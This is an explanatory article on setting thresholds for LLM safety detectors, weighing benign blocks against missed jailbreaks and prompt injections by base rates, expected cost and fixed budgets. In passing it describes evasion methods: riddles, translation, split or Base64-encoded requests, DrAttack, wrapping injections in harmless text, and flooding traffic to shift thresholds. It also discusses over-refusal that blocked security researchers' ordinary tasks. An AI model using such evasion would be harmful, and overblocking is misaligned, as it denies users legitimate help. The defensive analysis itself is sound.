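# Setting thresholds for AI safety detectors under a limit on blocked benign inputs

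## What a detector threshold decides

A safety detector is a classifier that a company runs alongside a large language model to catch attempts to misuse it. The detector scores the user's message, the model's reply, or both together (an exchange). A higher score means that the text looks more like an attack. The two most common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer that the model is trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows those instructions instead of doing the user's task.

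A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. In the simplest arrangement, the system blocks flagged inputs and passes the rest. Detectors don't separate attacks from harmless requests perfectly, so a threshold will let some attacks through or block some harmless requests, and usually it does both. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many of each kind of error to accept.

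### Where the score comes from

The most familiar kind of detector is a text classifier, a separate model trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary requests. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for prompt injections. It sits in front of the main model, forwards unchanged any query it classes as benign, and answers the others with a refusal.

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind by adding each user request to a fixed detection prompt and reading the judge's reply. The reply is already a verdict, so the operator has no threshold to adjust to trade false alarms against missed attacks. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled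 attacks and missed 9% of short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 7% and missed 16%. An operator who wanted error rates between these would have to rewrite the prompt, which might not produce them.

A probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, that computes a score from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

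Which text the detector scores also matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe a user who poses a riddle about "winter's breath" to ask how to make hydrochloric acid. The model's answer, which mentions sun's fire and sea's gift, looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer, but its meaning is fairly plain when read with the riddle.

### One threshold, two errors

The detector gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when s(x) > τ, where τ is the threshold. The table below shows which of ten invented inputs, five benign and five attacks, the detector flags at each of three thresholds.

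| Input | Kind | Score | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for ransomware | attack | 0.96 | block | block | block |
| The same request inside a spy story | attack | 0.88 | block | block | block |
| "How did intruders get into Equifax in 2017?" | benign | 0.71 | pass | block | block |
| The ransomware request in Zulu | attack | 0.64 | pass | block | block |
| The request split into small questions | attack | 0.52 | pass | block | block |
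| "Check my login page for security holes" | benign | 0.41 | pass | pass | block |
| The request scattered through a codebase | attack | 0.33 | pass | pass | block |
| "Why does this loop never end?" | benign | 0.22 | pass | pass | pass |
| "Shorten my cover letter" | benign | 0.09 | pass | pass | pass |
| "What goes well with lentils?" | benign | 0.03 | pass | pass | pass |
| Benign block rate | | | 0% | 20% | 40% |
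| Miss rate | | | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The benign block rate, also called the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign inputs that the system blocks. The miss rate is the share of attacks that get past the detector. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the miss rate from 60% to 0% and raises the benign block rate from 0% to 40%. No threshold brings both to zero, because the benign Equifax question scores higher than three of the attacks, and only a better detector could change that.

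The benign block rate and detection rate at the threshold in use make up the detector's operating point. At τ = 0.5, the operating point is (20%, 80%). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this pair for every possible threshold, with the benign block rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It starts at (0%, 0%), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (100%, 100%), where it flags everything. Flagging inputs at random gives a straight diagonal between those points, so any useful detector's curve bulges above it.

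Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is calculated without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign input, with a tie counting as half. The table has 25 pairs of one attack and one benign input, and the attack scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84.

A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer attacks when the operator limits the share of benign inputs it may block. A detector that ranks 1% of benign inputs above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. But if the operator will accept a benign block rate of only 0.5%, the threshold has to fall within that top 1%, above all the attacks, and the detector catches none of them. A second detector that ranks half the attacks above every benign input and scatters the other half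 randomly among the benign ones has an AUROC of only 0.75, yet it can catch half the attacks without blocking any benign inputs.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, also criticize published tests of jailbreak detectors for using AUROC, because it averages over the whole curve, including stretches where the benign block rate is far higher than any operator would tolerate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, accordingly treat ranking quality and allow-or-block decisions as separate things to measure. The gaps between detectors can be very large at strict settings. With the benign block rate held at 0.1%, Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 65.3% of injections, while PromptGuard, the best of the earlier detectors they tried, caught 9.4%. They trained their detector on one part of their benchmark and tested all the detectors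 on another, which probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Half the inputs in the table are attacks. Real traffic looks nothing like that, and the difference matters more than most people expect.

Suppose a service gets one million inputs a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. The share of attacks in all traffic is the base rate, written π, and here it is 0.1%. Give the service a detector with a 1% benign block rate and a 90% detection rate, which sounds respectable. It catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 benign inputs, which is 9,990. Out of 10,890 blocks in the day, 900 are correct, or about 8%. This last figure is the precision, the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks. In general,

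precision = π × detection rate ÷ (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × benign block rate).

With a benign block rate of 0.05%, the same day brings about 500 benign blocks. If the detector still caught 900 attacks, precision would rise to about 64%. But an operator who reaches 0.05% just by raising the threshold will catch fewer than 900, and how many fewer depends on the shape of the ROC curve at its far left end. If detection fell to 50%, about half the blocks would be correct and 500 attacks a day would get through.

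*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about intrusion detection systems, which scan a network's logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

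Axelsson then imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that π, the share of records that belong to an intrusion, is 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every one of those records would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of them would still have 58% of its alarms be real. But if the false alarm rate were one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system far more than missed intrusions do.

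His traffic figures were assumptions, as he admitted, but the arithmetic applies unchanged to language models. His worry that a lone security officer would start ignoring alarms after too many false ones applies less well, because a system that blocks prompts automatically doesn't need anyone to read its alarms. False alarms harm the blocked users instead, and the benign block rate measures that harm better than precision does. At a rate of 1%, a harmless request has a one in 100 chance of being blocked, regardless of how many attackers are active. Precision changes with the volume of attacks, and operators seldom know π with any confidence. That seems a good reason to set limits on the benign block rate and use precision to judge how strong the evidence from a flag is.

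The 0.05% figure is a realistic target. Cunningham and colleagues ran their detector silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of all queries, attacks included. Nobody sorted the flagged queries into benign and harmful, so the benign block rate was at most about 0.05%, but its exact value is unknown. Confusing the two rates can lead to impossible conclusions. In the example above, a detector that flagged 0.05% of all traffic would flag only 500 inputs, so it couldn't catch 900 attacks.

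### What each error costs

When a detector blocks a benign input, the user gets a refusal or a worse answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with detectors for cybersecurity and biology. It said at the launch that it had tuned them conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Security researchers soon complained. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said that the model refused tasks as innocent as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. These anecdotes don't show how often harmless requests are blocked. The 5% figure doesn't either, because it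 counts sessions, and a session can hold many messages. If each message had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the detector, a session of twenty messages would trigger it about 5% of the time.

Blocking benign inputs also hurts the operator, because it makes the product less useful and can make the detector impractical to deploy. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and Cunningham and colleagues write that this limited its viability for deployment. But a broad detector can let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic explained that it began with a very broad biology classifier on Fable 5 because the alternative was to hold the model back until its safeguards improved. Operators then face pressure to block less. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*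 (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic called its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. A drop in total blocks can't confirm that by itself, because the total includes both benign requests and attacks.

The harm from a missed attack depends on what gets through. Jacob and colleagues describe an email assistant that reads a malicious message and starts sending spam without its owner's approval, which is a nuisance. Misses in biology can be far more serious. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, recounts a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity, and the user had ties to a military research institute.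 Anthropic commented that intent is hard to judge here because vaccine developers use many of the same methods. Operators therefore often don't have the clear labels shown in the "kind" column of the table above, and every error rate depends on somebody's decision about what counts as an attack.

A miss doesn't always lead to harm, either. The model behind the detector may still refuse the prompt or give an answer too vague to use. But it is hard to tell which misses are harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked the labels from two published tests of harmfulness, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels didn't reliably track actionable harm. They therefore interpret their detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how many harmful outputs were prevented.

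Benign blocks are frequent but usually do little harm, while misses are rare but occasionally do severe harm, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. An operator can still assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár and colleagues did this, counting a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. An operator who would rather not choose weights can set the highest rate of benign blocks it will accept and catch as many attacks as it can within that limit. Or it can limit misses and accept however many benign blocks result, perhaps reducing their effect by passing flagged requests to a less capable model.

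## Choosing a threshold by weighing the two errors

An operator who weighs the two errors assigns a penalty to each benign block, C_fp, and to each missed attack, C_miss, and chooses the threshold with the lowest total penalty. The case for this is strong because a fixed limit on benign blocks ignores how many more attacks a change in threshold would stop. A 1% limit forbids raising the benign block rate from 0.9% to 1.1%, even if that would stop half the remaining attacks. It also gives the operator no reason to stop at 0.2% when going further catches almost nothing more. By minimizing the total penalty, the operator can take both situations into account, as well as what they know about how common and how harmful attacks are, without having to justify a round-number limit.

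### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that an input has probability p of being an attack. If the system blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, because blocking only does harm when the input is benign. If the system passes it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_miss, and rearranging this gives the rule: block when

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a benign block, the system should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. About 99 out of 100 inputs just above that threshold will be harmless, but blocking them all still does less expected harm than letting them all through. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can also do harm or good, and remarks that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most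 likely legitimate. If correct decisions do neither, only the ratio between how bad the two errors are matters, so the operator can set the threshold by deciding how many benign blocks it would accept to stop one more attack, without putting a dollar value on either error.

The relative harm of the two errors can differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it, so the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. A safety detector could likewise have a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for requests that could at worst produce spam.

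### Matching the probability to real traffic

The p in the rule must be the probability of an attack in the traffic the detector will face. Developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, and a score learned from such data is far too high for traffic where attacks are rare.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write the probability as odds, p ÷ (1 − p). Then

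odds of attack = π ÷ (1 − π) × likelihood ratio,

where π is the base rate and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common this score is among attacks than among benign inputs. In a balanced training set the first factor is 1, so a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, means a likelihood ratio of nine. When one input in 1,000 is an attack, the first factor is 1/999 and the odds fall to 9/999. The detector outputs 0.9, and the real chance of an attack is about 0.9%.

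An operator who skips this step can set the threshold far too low. With this detector and this traffic, an operator who wants to block anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack needs a threshold of about 0.91. A threshold of 0.01 would block inputs with as little as a one in 99,000 chance of being attacks.

Elkan proves the correction for any pair of base rates, provided the mix of inputs within the attacks and within the benign inputs stays the same. The scores also have to be accurate probabilities to begin with, which is doubtful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that detectors built on language models tend to be overconfident, and that their scores are far from the true probabilities under attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that part of the problem in prompt-injection detectors is that they respond more to harmful-sounding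 content than to the structure of an injection. An attacker can therefore keep the score low by wrapping the injection in harmless text, and adjusting for the base rate will not correct that score.

A detector can still rank inputs well when its probabilities are wrong. Elkan makes this point about naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind whose probabilities are usually too extreme, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. For a safety detector, the operator measures both error rates at each threshold on labelled data and picks the threshold with the lowest

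expected cost per input = (1 − π) × C_fp × benign block rate + π × C_miss × miss rate.

The service in the earlier example receives one million inputs a day, 1,000 of them attacks. Suppose its operator has narrowed the choice to two thresholds.

| | Strict flagging (high threshold) | Loose flagging (low threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign block rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 95% |
| Benign blocks per day | 999 | 49,950 |
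| Missed attacks per day | 400 | 50 |
| F1 on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| F1 on the day's traffic | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The low threshold stops 350 more attacks than the high threshold but blocks 48,951 more benign inputs, or about 140 for each extra attack stopped. The low threshold is the better choice if the operator thinks missing one attack is worse than blocking 140 benign inputs, and the high threshold is better otherwise. The operator can decide this without estimating exactly how much worse a miss is than a benign block.

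The same sum shows whether a threshold is worth using. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that have started following an attacker's instructions. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks, and would raise about 250 if 0.1% were. If each alert led to a block, this threshold would be better than having no detector only if missing an attack did more harm than blocking about 12 benign cases at the 2% attack rate, or about 250 at the 0.1% rate.

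### What the default and F1 assume about costs

Developers who don't want to state costs commonly use one of two substitutes. The simpler is to leave the threshold at 0.5. If the scores are true probabilities for the deployed traffic, this minimizes the total number of errors, which amounts to treating a miss and a benign block as equally bad. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms make this choice implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy. But if the scores come from balanced training data and one input in 1,000 is an attack, a score of 0.5 means a 0.1% chance of attack, and using 0.5 as the threshold amounts to treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a benign block. A developer who keeps the default therefore accepts a cost ratio without knowing what it is. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, takes a more useful approach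 and reports results both at 0.5 and at a threshold set from legitimate replies.

The other substitute is the threshold that maximizes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. If TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of benign blocks and FN the number of misses, then

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 ignores the benign inputs that pass, but it still depends on the share of attacks in the validation set, because FP grows with the number of benign inputs. In the table above, the low threshold has the higher F1 on balanced data (0.95 against 0.75), while the high threshold has the higher F1 on the day's traffic (0.46 against 0.04). The detector and its error rates are the same in both comparisons, and only the share of attacks differs. A developer who maximizes F1 on balanced data will block 50 times as many benign inputs in deployment as one who used a realistic share.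 Precision also drops as attacks become rarer. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), with its threshold tuned on validation data, precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when the scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the detector can reach. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged inputs plus the number of attacks. Flagging one more input, with probability p of being an attack, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator. That raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so flagging should stop where p equals half of F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

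Putting this threshold into the expected-cost rule gives the cost ratio that F1 implies, which is (2 − F1) ÷ F1. A miss counts as much as 1.2 benign blocks if the best F1 is 0.9, and as much as 19 if it is 0.1. A worse detector therefore puts more weight on a miss, though a missed attack does no more harm than before. Lipton and colleagues prove that a useless detector, one that gives every input the same score, maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. They also show that the decision on one input can depend on the others in its batch. If an input has a 10% chance of being an attack and every other input in a large batch has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the input passes. If the same input is the most suspicious in its batch, flagging it gives the highest F1.

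Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) show in *Reflex-Guard* how an F1 threshold can perform well overall but miss every tested attack of one kind. Their detector is a small classifier that scores a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. They built a dataset of 30,568 prompts, 50.9% of them harmful, named maximum F1 as their criterion for the best threshold, and used a default of 0.25. At that setting, their best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful test prompts with 95.2% precision. In separate tests, it caught all 60 attacks that add a string of adversarial characters and all 100 that encode the request in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. It caught none of the 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces and reassembles them in a harmless template.

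Those 60 prompts weren't in the main test set, so they couldn't affect its F1. Including them and counting all 60 as misses would lower the F1 by only about 0.01. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 caught every DrAttack prompt and flagged none of 2,000 benign ones. They suggest switching to it when a prompt has DrAttack's typical framing, such as an appeal to research. I would be wary of the finding that it flagged no benign prompts.

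Precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 means that over 100 benign test prompts scored above 0.25, but the highest benign score given in the paper is 0.027. Most DrAttack scores are reported as between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss them. Both sets of figures are consistent with the detector missing every DrAttack prompt at 0.25, but neither supports the claim that lowering the threshold to 0.03 would catch these prompts without blocking more benign ones.

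### Weighted scores in practice

The ten-to-one weighting that Kramár and colleagues chose for their Gemini probes is part of a weighted average of error rates on several sets of prompts. They gave a weight of 50 to false flags on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false flags on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but accepted an occasional flag on a security question.

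These weights are easy to misread because they apply to error rates rather than individual errors. In the service above, one percentage point of benign block rate is 9,990 inputs a day, and one percentage point of miss rate is ten attacks. If the benign block rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, one miss still counts about 100 times as much as one benign block. If only one input in 100,000 were an attack, the same weights would make one miss count about 10,000 times as much as one benign block.

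Only two of the weights in the formula, 50 and 5, affected the choice of threshold, because only the sets of short ordinary prompts and short attacks had a validation portion. The team used the weight of 2 later, when they scored the finished detectors on test data. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary test prompts and 6.7% of the harmless security questions.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the same probe design, the change cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised false flags on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weights also helped decide which of 100 trained copies of the probe to keep, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Of two language-model judges whose answers stayed the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower weighted error than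 Gemini 2.5 Flash under the old weights but a higher one under the new weights. The team also tried a measure with hard cutoffs on false positive rates, but dropped it because its sudden jumps were too confusing.

A single score can go wrong more seriously if one of its terms measures the wrong thing. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, searched 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings around a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The search minimized

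0.4 × malware attack success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × benign harmful-response rate + 0.1 × response time,

with each term normalized. The third term is the share of benign prompts whose final responses a classifier labels harmful. It is supposed to stand in for excessive refusal, but a refusal doesn't count as an error, and replacing a flagged answer with a refusal can improve the score. With no safety instructions, adding a filter that replaced answers scoring 0.5 or more cut this rate from 42% to 22%. Some of that apparent gain may be harmless answers that users never received. Abdulkadir picked the weights by hand, tested at most 50 prompts of each kind, and suggested that a real deployment would treat the terms as separate objectives or put constraints on them.

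### When the costs and the base rate are uncertain

The main objection to weighing the errors is that operators rarely know how much harm each one does. Kramár and colleagues changed their weighting after seeing the error rates it produced, which suggests that they had firmer views about tolerable error rates than about the relative harm of each error. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calculates the expected harm from a monitor's errors at each threshold for a toy language task, and warns that anyone deploying such a monitor would have to measure the harm again.

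Researchers can compare detectors over many possible error costs instead of settling on one set. Drummond and Holte (2005) discuss expected cost under a range of cost ratios, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue for judging forecasts across thresholds and base rates. These comparisons help an operator choose a detector, but the operator still has to run it at one threshold.

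Uncertainty about how bad each error is matters most where the harm could be catastrophic. Suppose an operator considers one missed bioweapons request as bad as a million blocked benign inputs. The rule then requires blocking anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. If the base rate is one in 1,000, an input can pass only if its score is at least about 1,000 times more common among benign inputs than among attacks. Few detectors are likely to clear most traffic that confidently, so the operator's rough guess would lead the system to block a great many harmless requests.

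Attackers also change the base rate. If a miss is counted as equal to 99 benign blocks and the detector was trained on balanced data, the best threshold is a score of 0.91 when 0.1% of inputs are attacks, and 0.50 when 1% are. An operator who updates the threshold as the base rate changes would therefore block more harmless users during a wave of attacks, and somebody could cause this on purpose by flooding the service with crude jailbreaks. The operator also can't measure the base rate directly, because some attacks go undetected. Attackers change their methods too, which breaks the assumption behind Elkan's correction.

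Defenders of the cost approach reply that a fixed limit doesn't avoid any of this, because every limit implies a cost ratio. In the table above, a limit of 1% rules out the low threshold, so an operator who adopts it is acting as if a miss were at most about 140 times as bad as blocking a benign input. I think the defenders are right, and that this is a good reason to calculate the implied ratio before choosing a limit. But the operator can set and enforce the limit using only benign inputs, which it has in abundance, without first estimating how many attacks it faces or how much harm each would do.

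## Fixing a limit on benign blocks and minimising misses

An operator with a benign-block budget first decides what share of harmless inputs it can afford to block, then catches as many attacks as it can without exceeding that share. With the budget written as α, the problem is to

minimize the miss rate, subject to a benign block rate of at most α.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) states the same problem for classifiers in general and treats α as the user's tolerance for the error they most want to control. The approach is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved the problem for tests of scientific hypotheses.

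### Why the best rule uses a likelihood ratio

Imagine an operator who knows exactly how common every possible input is among benign inputs and among attacks, and who can block any collection of inputs it likes. For each input x, let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, the number of times more common x is among attacks than among benign inputs. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that no rule within the budget catches more attacks than the one that blocks x when

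L(x) > c,

where c is the number that makes the benign block rate exactly α.

To see why, compare this rule with any other rule that stays within the limit, and ignore the inputs that both block. Let A be the inputs that only the likelihood-ratio rule blocks, and B the inputs that only the other rule blocks. The likelihood-ratio rule blocks as many benign inputs as the limit allows, so A contains at least as large a share of all benign inputs as B does. Every input in A is more than c times as common among attacks as among benign inputs, so A's share of all attacks is at least c times its share of benign inputs. Every input in B is at most c times as common among attacks, so B's share of all attacks is at most c times its share of benign inputs. A therefore contains at least as many attacks as B, so the other rule can't block more attacks than the likelihood-ratio rule.

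Suppose that one kind of request makes up 0.5% of benign inputs and 20% of attacks, and another makes up 0.5% of benign inputs and 5% of attacks. Blocking either kind adds 0.5 percentage points to the share of benign inputs blocked, but blocking the first stops four times as many attacks. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the ratio of benign share to attack share as the price of adding a point to the region that a test rejects.

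Ties complicate the result. Suppose 0.4% of benign inputs get the highest score a detector can give, and another 2% all get the next highest. With a 1% budget, the operator can block the 0.4%, but blocking the tied group as well would bring the total to 2.4%. To use the whole budget, the operator would have to block 30% of the tied group at random, since 0.4% + 0.3 × 2% = 1%. When there are ties, the lemma holds for every budget only if such randomization is allowed. Neyman and Pearson assumed continuous distributions in their proof, so they didn't need it. Random blocking is a poor idea for a safety detector, because an attacker whose prompt falls in the tied group can send it again. The operator will usually do better to leave the remaining 0.6% unused.

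### Setting the threshold from benign inputs alone

Operators set a threshold on a detector's score because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a piece of text. Raising the threshold never catches more attacks, so the best threshold for a given detector is the lowest one that keeps benign blocks within the limit.

To find the threshold, the operator needs only a calibration set, a collection of benign inputs to run through the detector. If the set has 100,000 inputs, all with different scores, and the budget is 1%, the threshold is the 1,001st highest score, so that exactly 1,000 inputs lie above it. Because the sample is finite, the threshold will be slightly off, so a careful operator adds a margin. The operator still needs attacks to train the detector and to measure how many it misses, but not to set or check the threshold.

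The inputs in the calibration set have to be benign. If an operator flagged the top 1% of all traffic to avoid sorting it, an attacker could send crude jailbreaks in bulk until they filled that 1%, which would raise the threshold and let subtler attacks pass.

A worked example shows how much a budget can reduce detection. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and attack scores follow N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. Tong and colleagues also use this pair of curves. The detector's AUROC is 0.92, which many people would call good. The table applies three budgets to the service from the earlier sections, which gets one million inputs a day, 1,000 of them attacks.

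| Budget α | Threshold | Miss rate | Benign blocks per day | Missed attacks per day | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 36% | 49,950 | 361 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 63% | 9,990 | 628 | 14.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 86% | 999 | 862 | 65.4 |

Each threshold depends only on the benign curve. For example, 5% of N(0,1) lies above 1.645, so a 5% limit on blocked benign inputs puts the threshold at 1.645. The miss rate is the share of the attack curve below the threshold. With a 1% limit, this detector misses more than half of attacks.

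For these two curves the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2s − 2), which rises with s, so blocking high scores is the same as blocking high likelihood ratios. No other rule based on the score would catch more attacks under the same limit on benign blocks. The same thresholds would be best if the attack scores averaged 1 or 3 instead of 2. Neyman and Pearson found this for tests of a normal mean, where one threshold is best against every alternative on the same side of the null mean.

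With real detectors, a higher score may not mean that an input is more likely to be an attack. If some encoded attacks were so unusual that a detector gave them lower scores than almost any ordinary request, the best rule would block very low scores as well as very high ones. A score that ranks inputs perfectly for one mix of attacks may also rank them badly for another, so the lemma guarantees the best result only against the attacks used to calculate the ratio.

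### The cost ratio behind a budget

Setting a limit on benign blocks and assigning weights to the two kinds of error are two ways of choosing the same threshold. The 1933 proof uses this equivalence by replacing the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, minimizing the benign block rate minus k times the detection rate. The constant k is chosen so that the benign block rate equals α.

The likelihood ratio at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there. At the 1% budget the slope is 14.2, so if the operator lowered the threshold just enough to block another 0.01% of benign inputs, it would catch about 0.142% more of the attacks. For the service above, that means roughly 100 more benign blocks and 1.4 more attacks stopped each day, or about 70 benign blocks for each extra attack. An operator who thinks that price too high should have a tighter budget, and one who thinks it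 a bargain should have a looser one. A 1% budget is exactly right only for somebody who considers a miss 70 times as bad as a benign block. The expected-cost rule gives the same answer in general:

C_miss ÷ C_fp = (1 − π) ÷ (π × L),

where π is the base rate and L is the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

By this formula, choosing the 5% budget implies that a miss is 275 times as bad as a benign block, while choosing the 0.1% budget implies that it is only 15 times as bad. With this detector, only an operator who is fairly relaxed about missed attacks would choose the 0.1% budget.

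The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. If attacks rose from one input in 1,000 to one in 100 and the operator kept its 1% budget, it would be treating a miss as only seven times as bad as a benign block. A fixed budget is therefore a disadvantage during a wave of attacks, when allowing each extra benign block would stop more attacks than usual. But it also prevents attackers from getting more harmless users blocked by flooding the service.

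### How much detection survives a tight budget

The bell curves are an idealization, and detectors can do worse under a tight limit on benign blocks than their AUROC suggests. The fullest published figures on this come from Jacob and colleagues, who designed their PromptShield detector around this way of setting thresholds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples, about half of them prompt injections. The benign half included ordinary chat messages and requests assembled by applications. They then tested the detector on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, with injections that used different phrases from those in training.

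To set a threshold, the PromptShield paper computed the rates of benign blocks and misses across a range of thresholds, then interpolated to find one whose benign block rate was within 25% of the target. It applied the same procedure to earlier detectors. The table shows the detection rate at each target for two versions of PromptShield and two of the earlier detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | α = 1% | α = 0.5% | α = 0.1% | α = 0.05% |
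|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa, 184 million parameters) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

The larger PromptShield has a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998, yet it misses over half the injections when the limit on benign blocks is 0.05%. If benign and injection scores followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the detection rates at the four limits would be about 96%, 93%, 84% and 78%. The real detector's rate falls much faster as the limit tightens, which suggests that a small number of benign inputs get very high scores.

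The zero for the smaller version is a different kind of failure. Jacob and colleagues recorded a zero where no threshold below 1.0 reached the target. Most likely, too many benign inputs are bunched at the very top of the scale, so the detector can't block some of them without blocking the rest.

These results also show why an operator has to measure the threshold instead of guessing it. At the default of 0.5, PromptGuard blocked 2.9% of benign inputs and caught 22.8% of injections. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered the benign block rate only to 1.8%, and reaching about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988.

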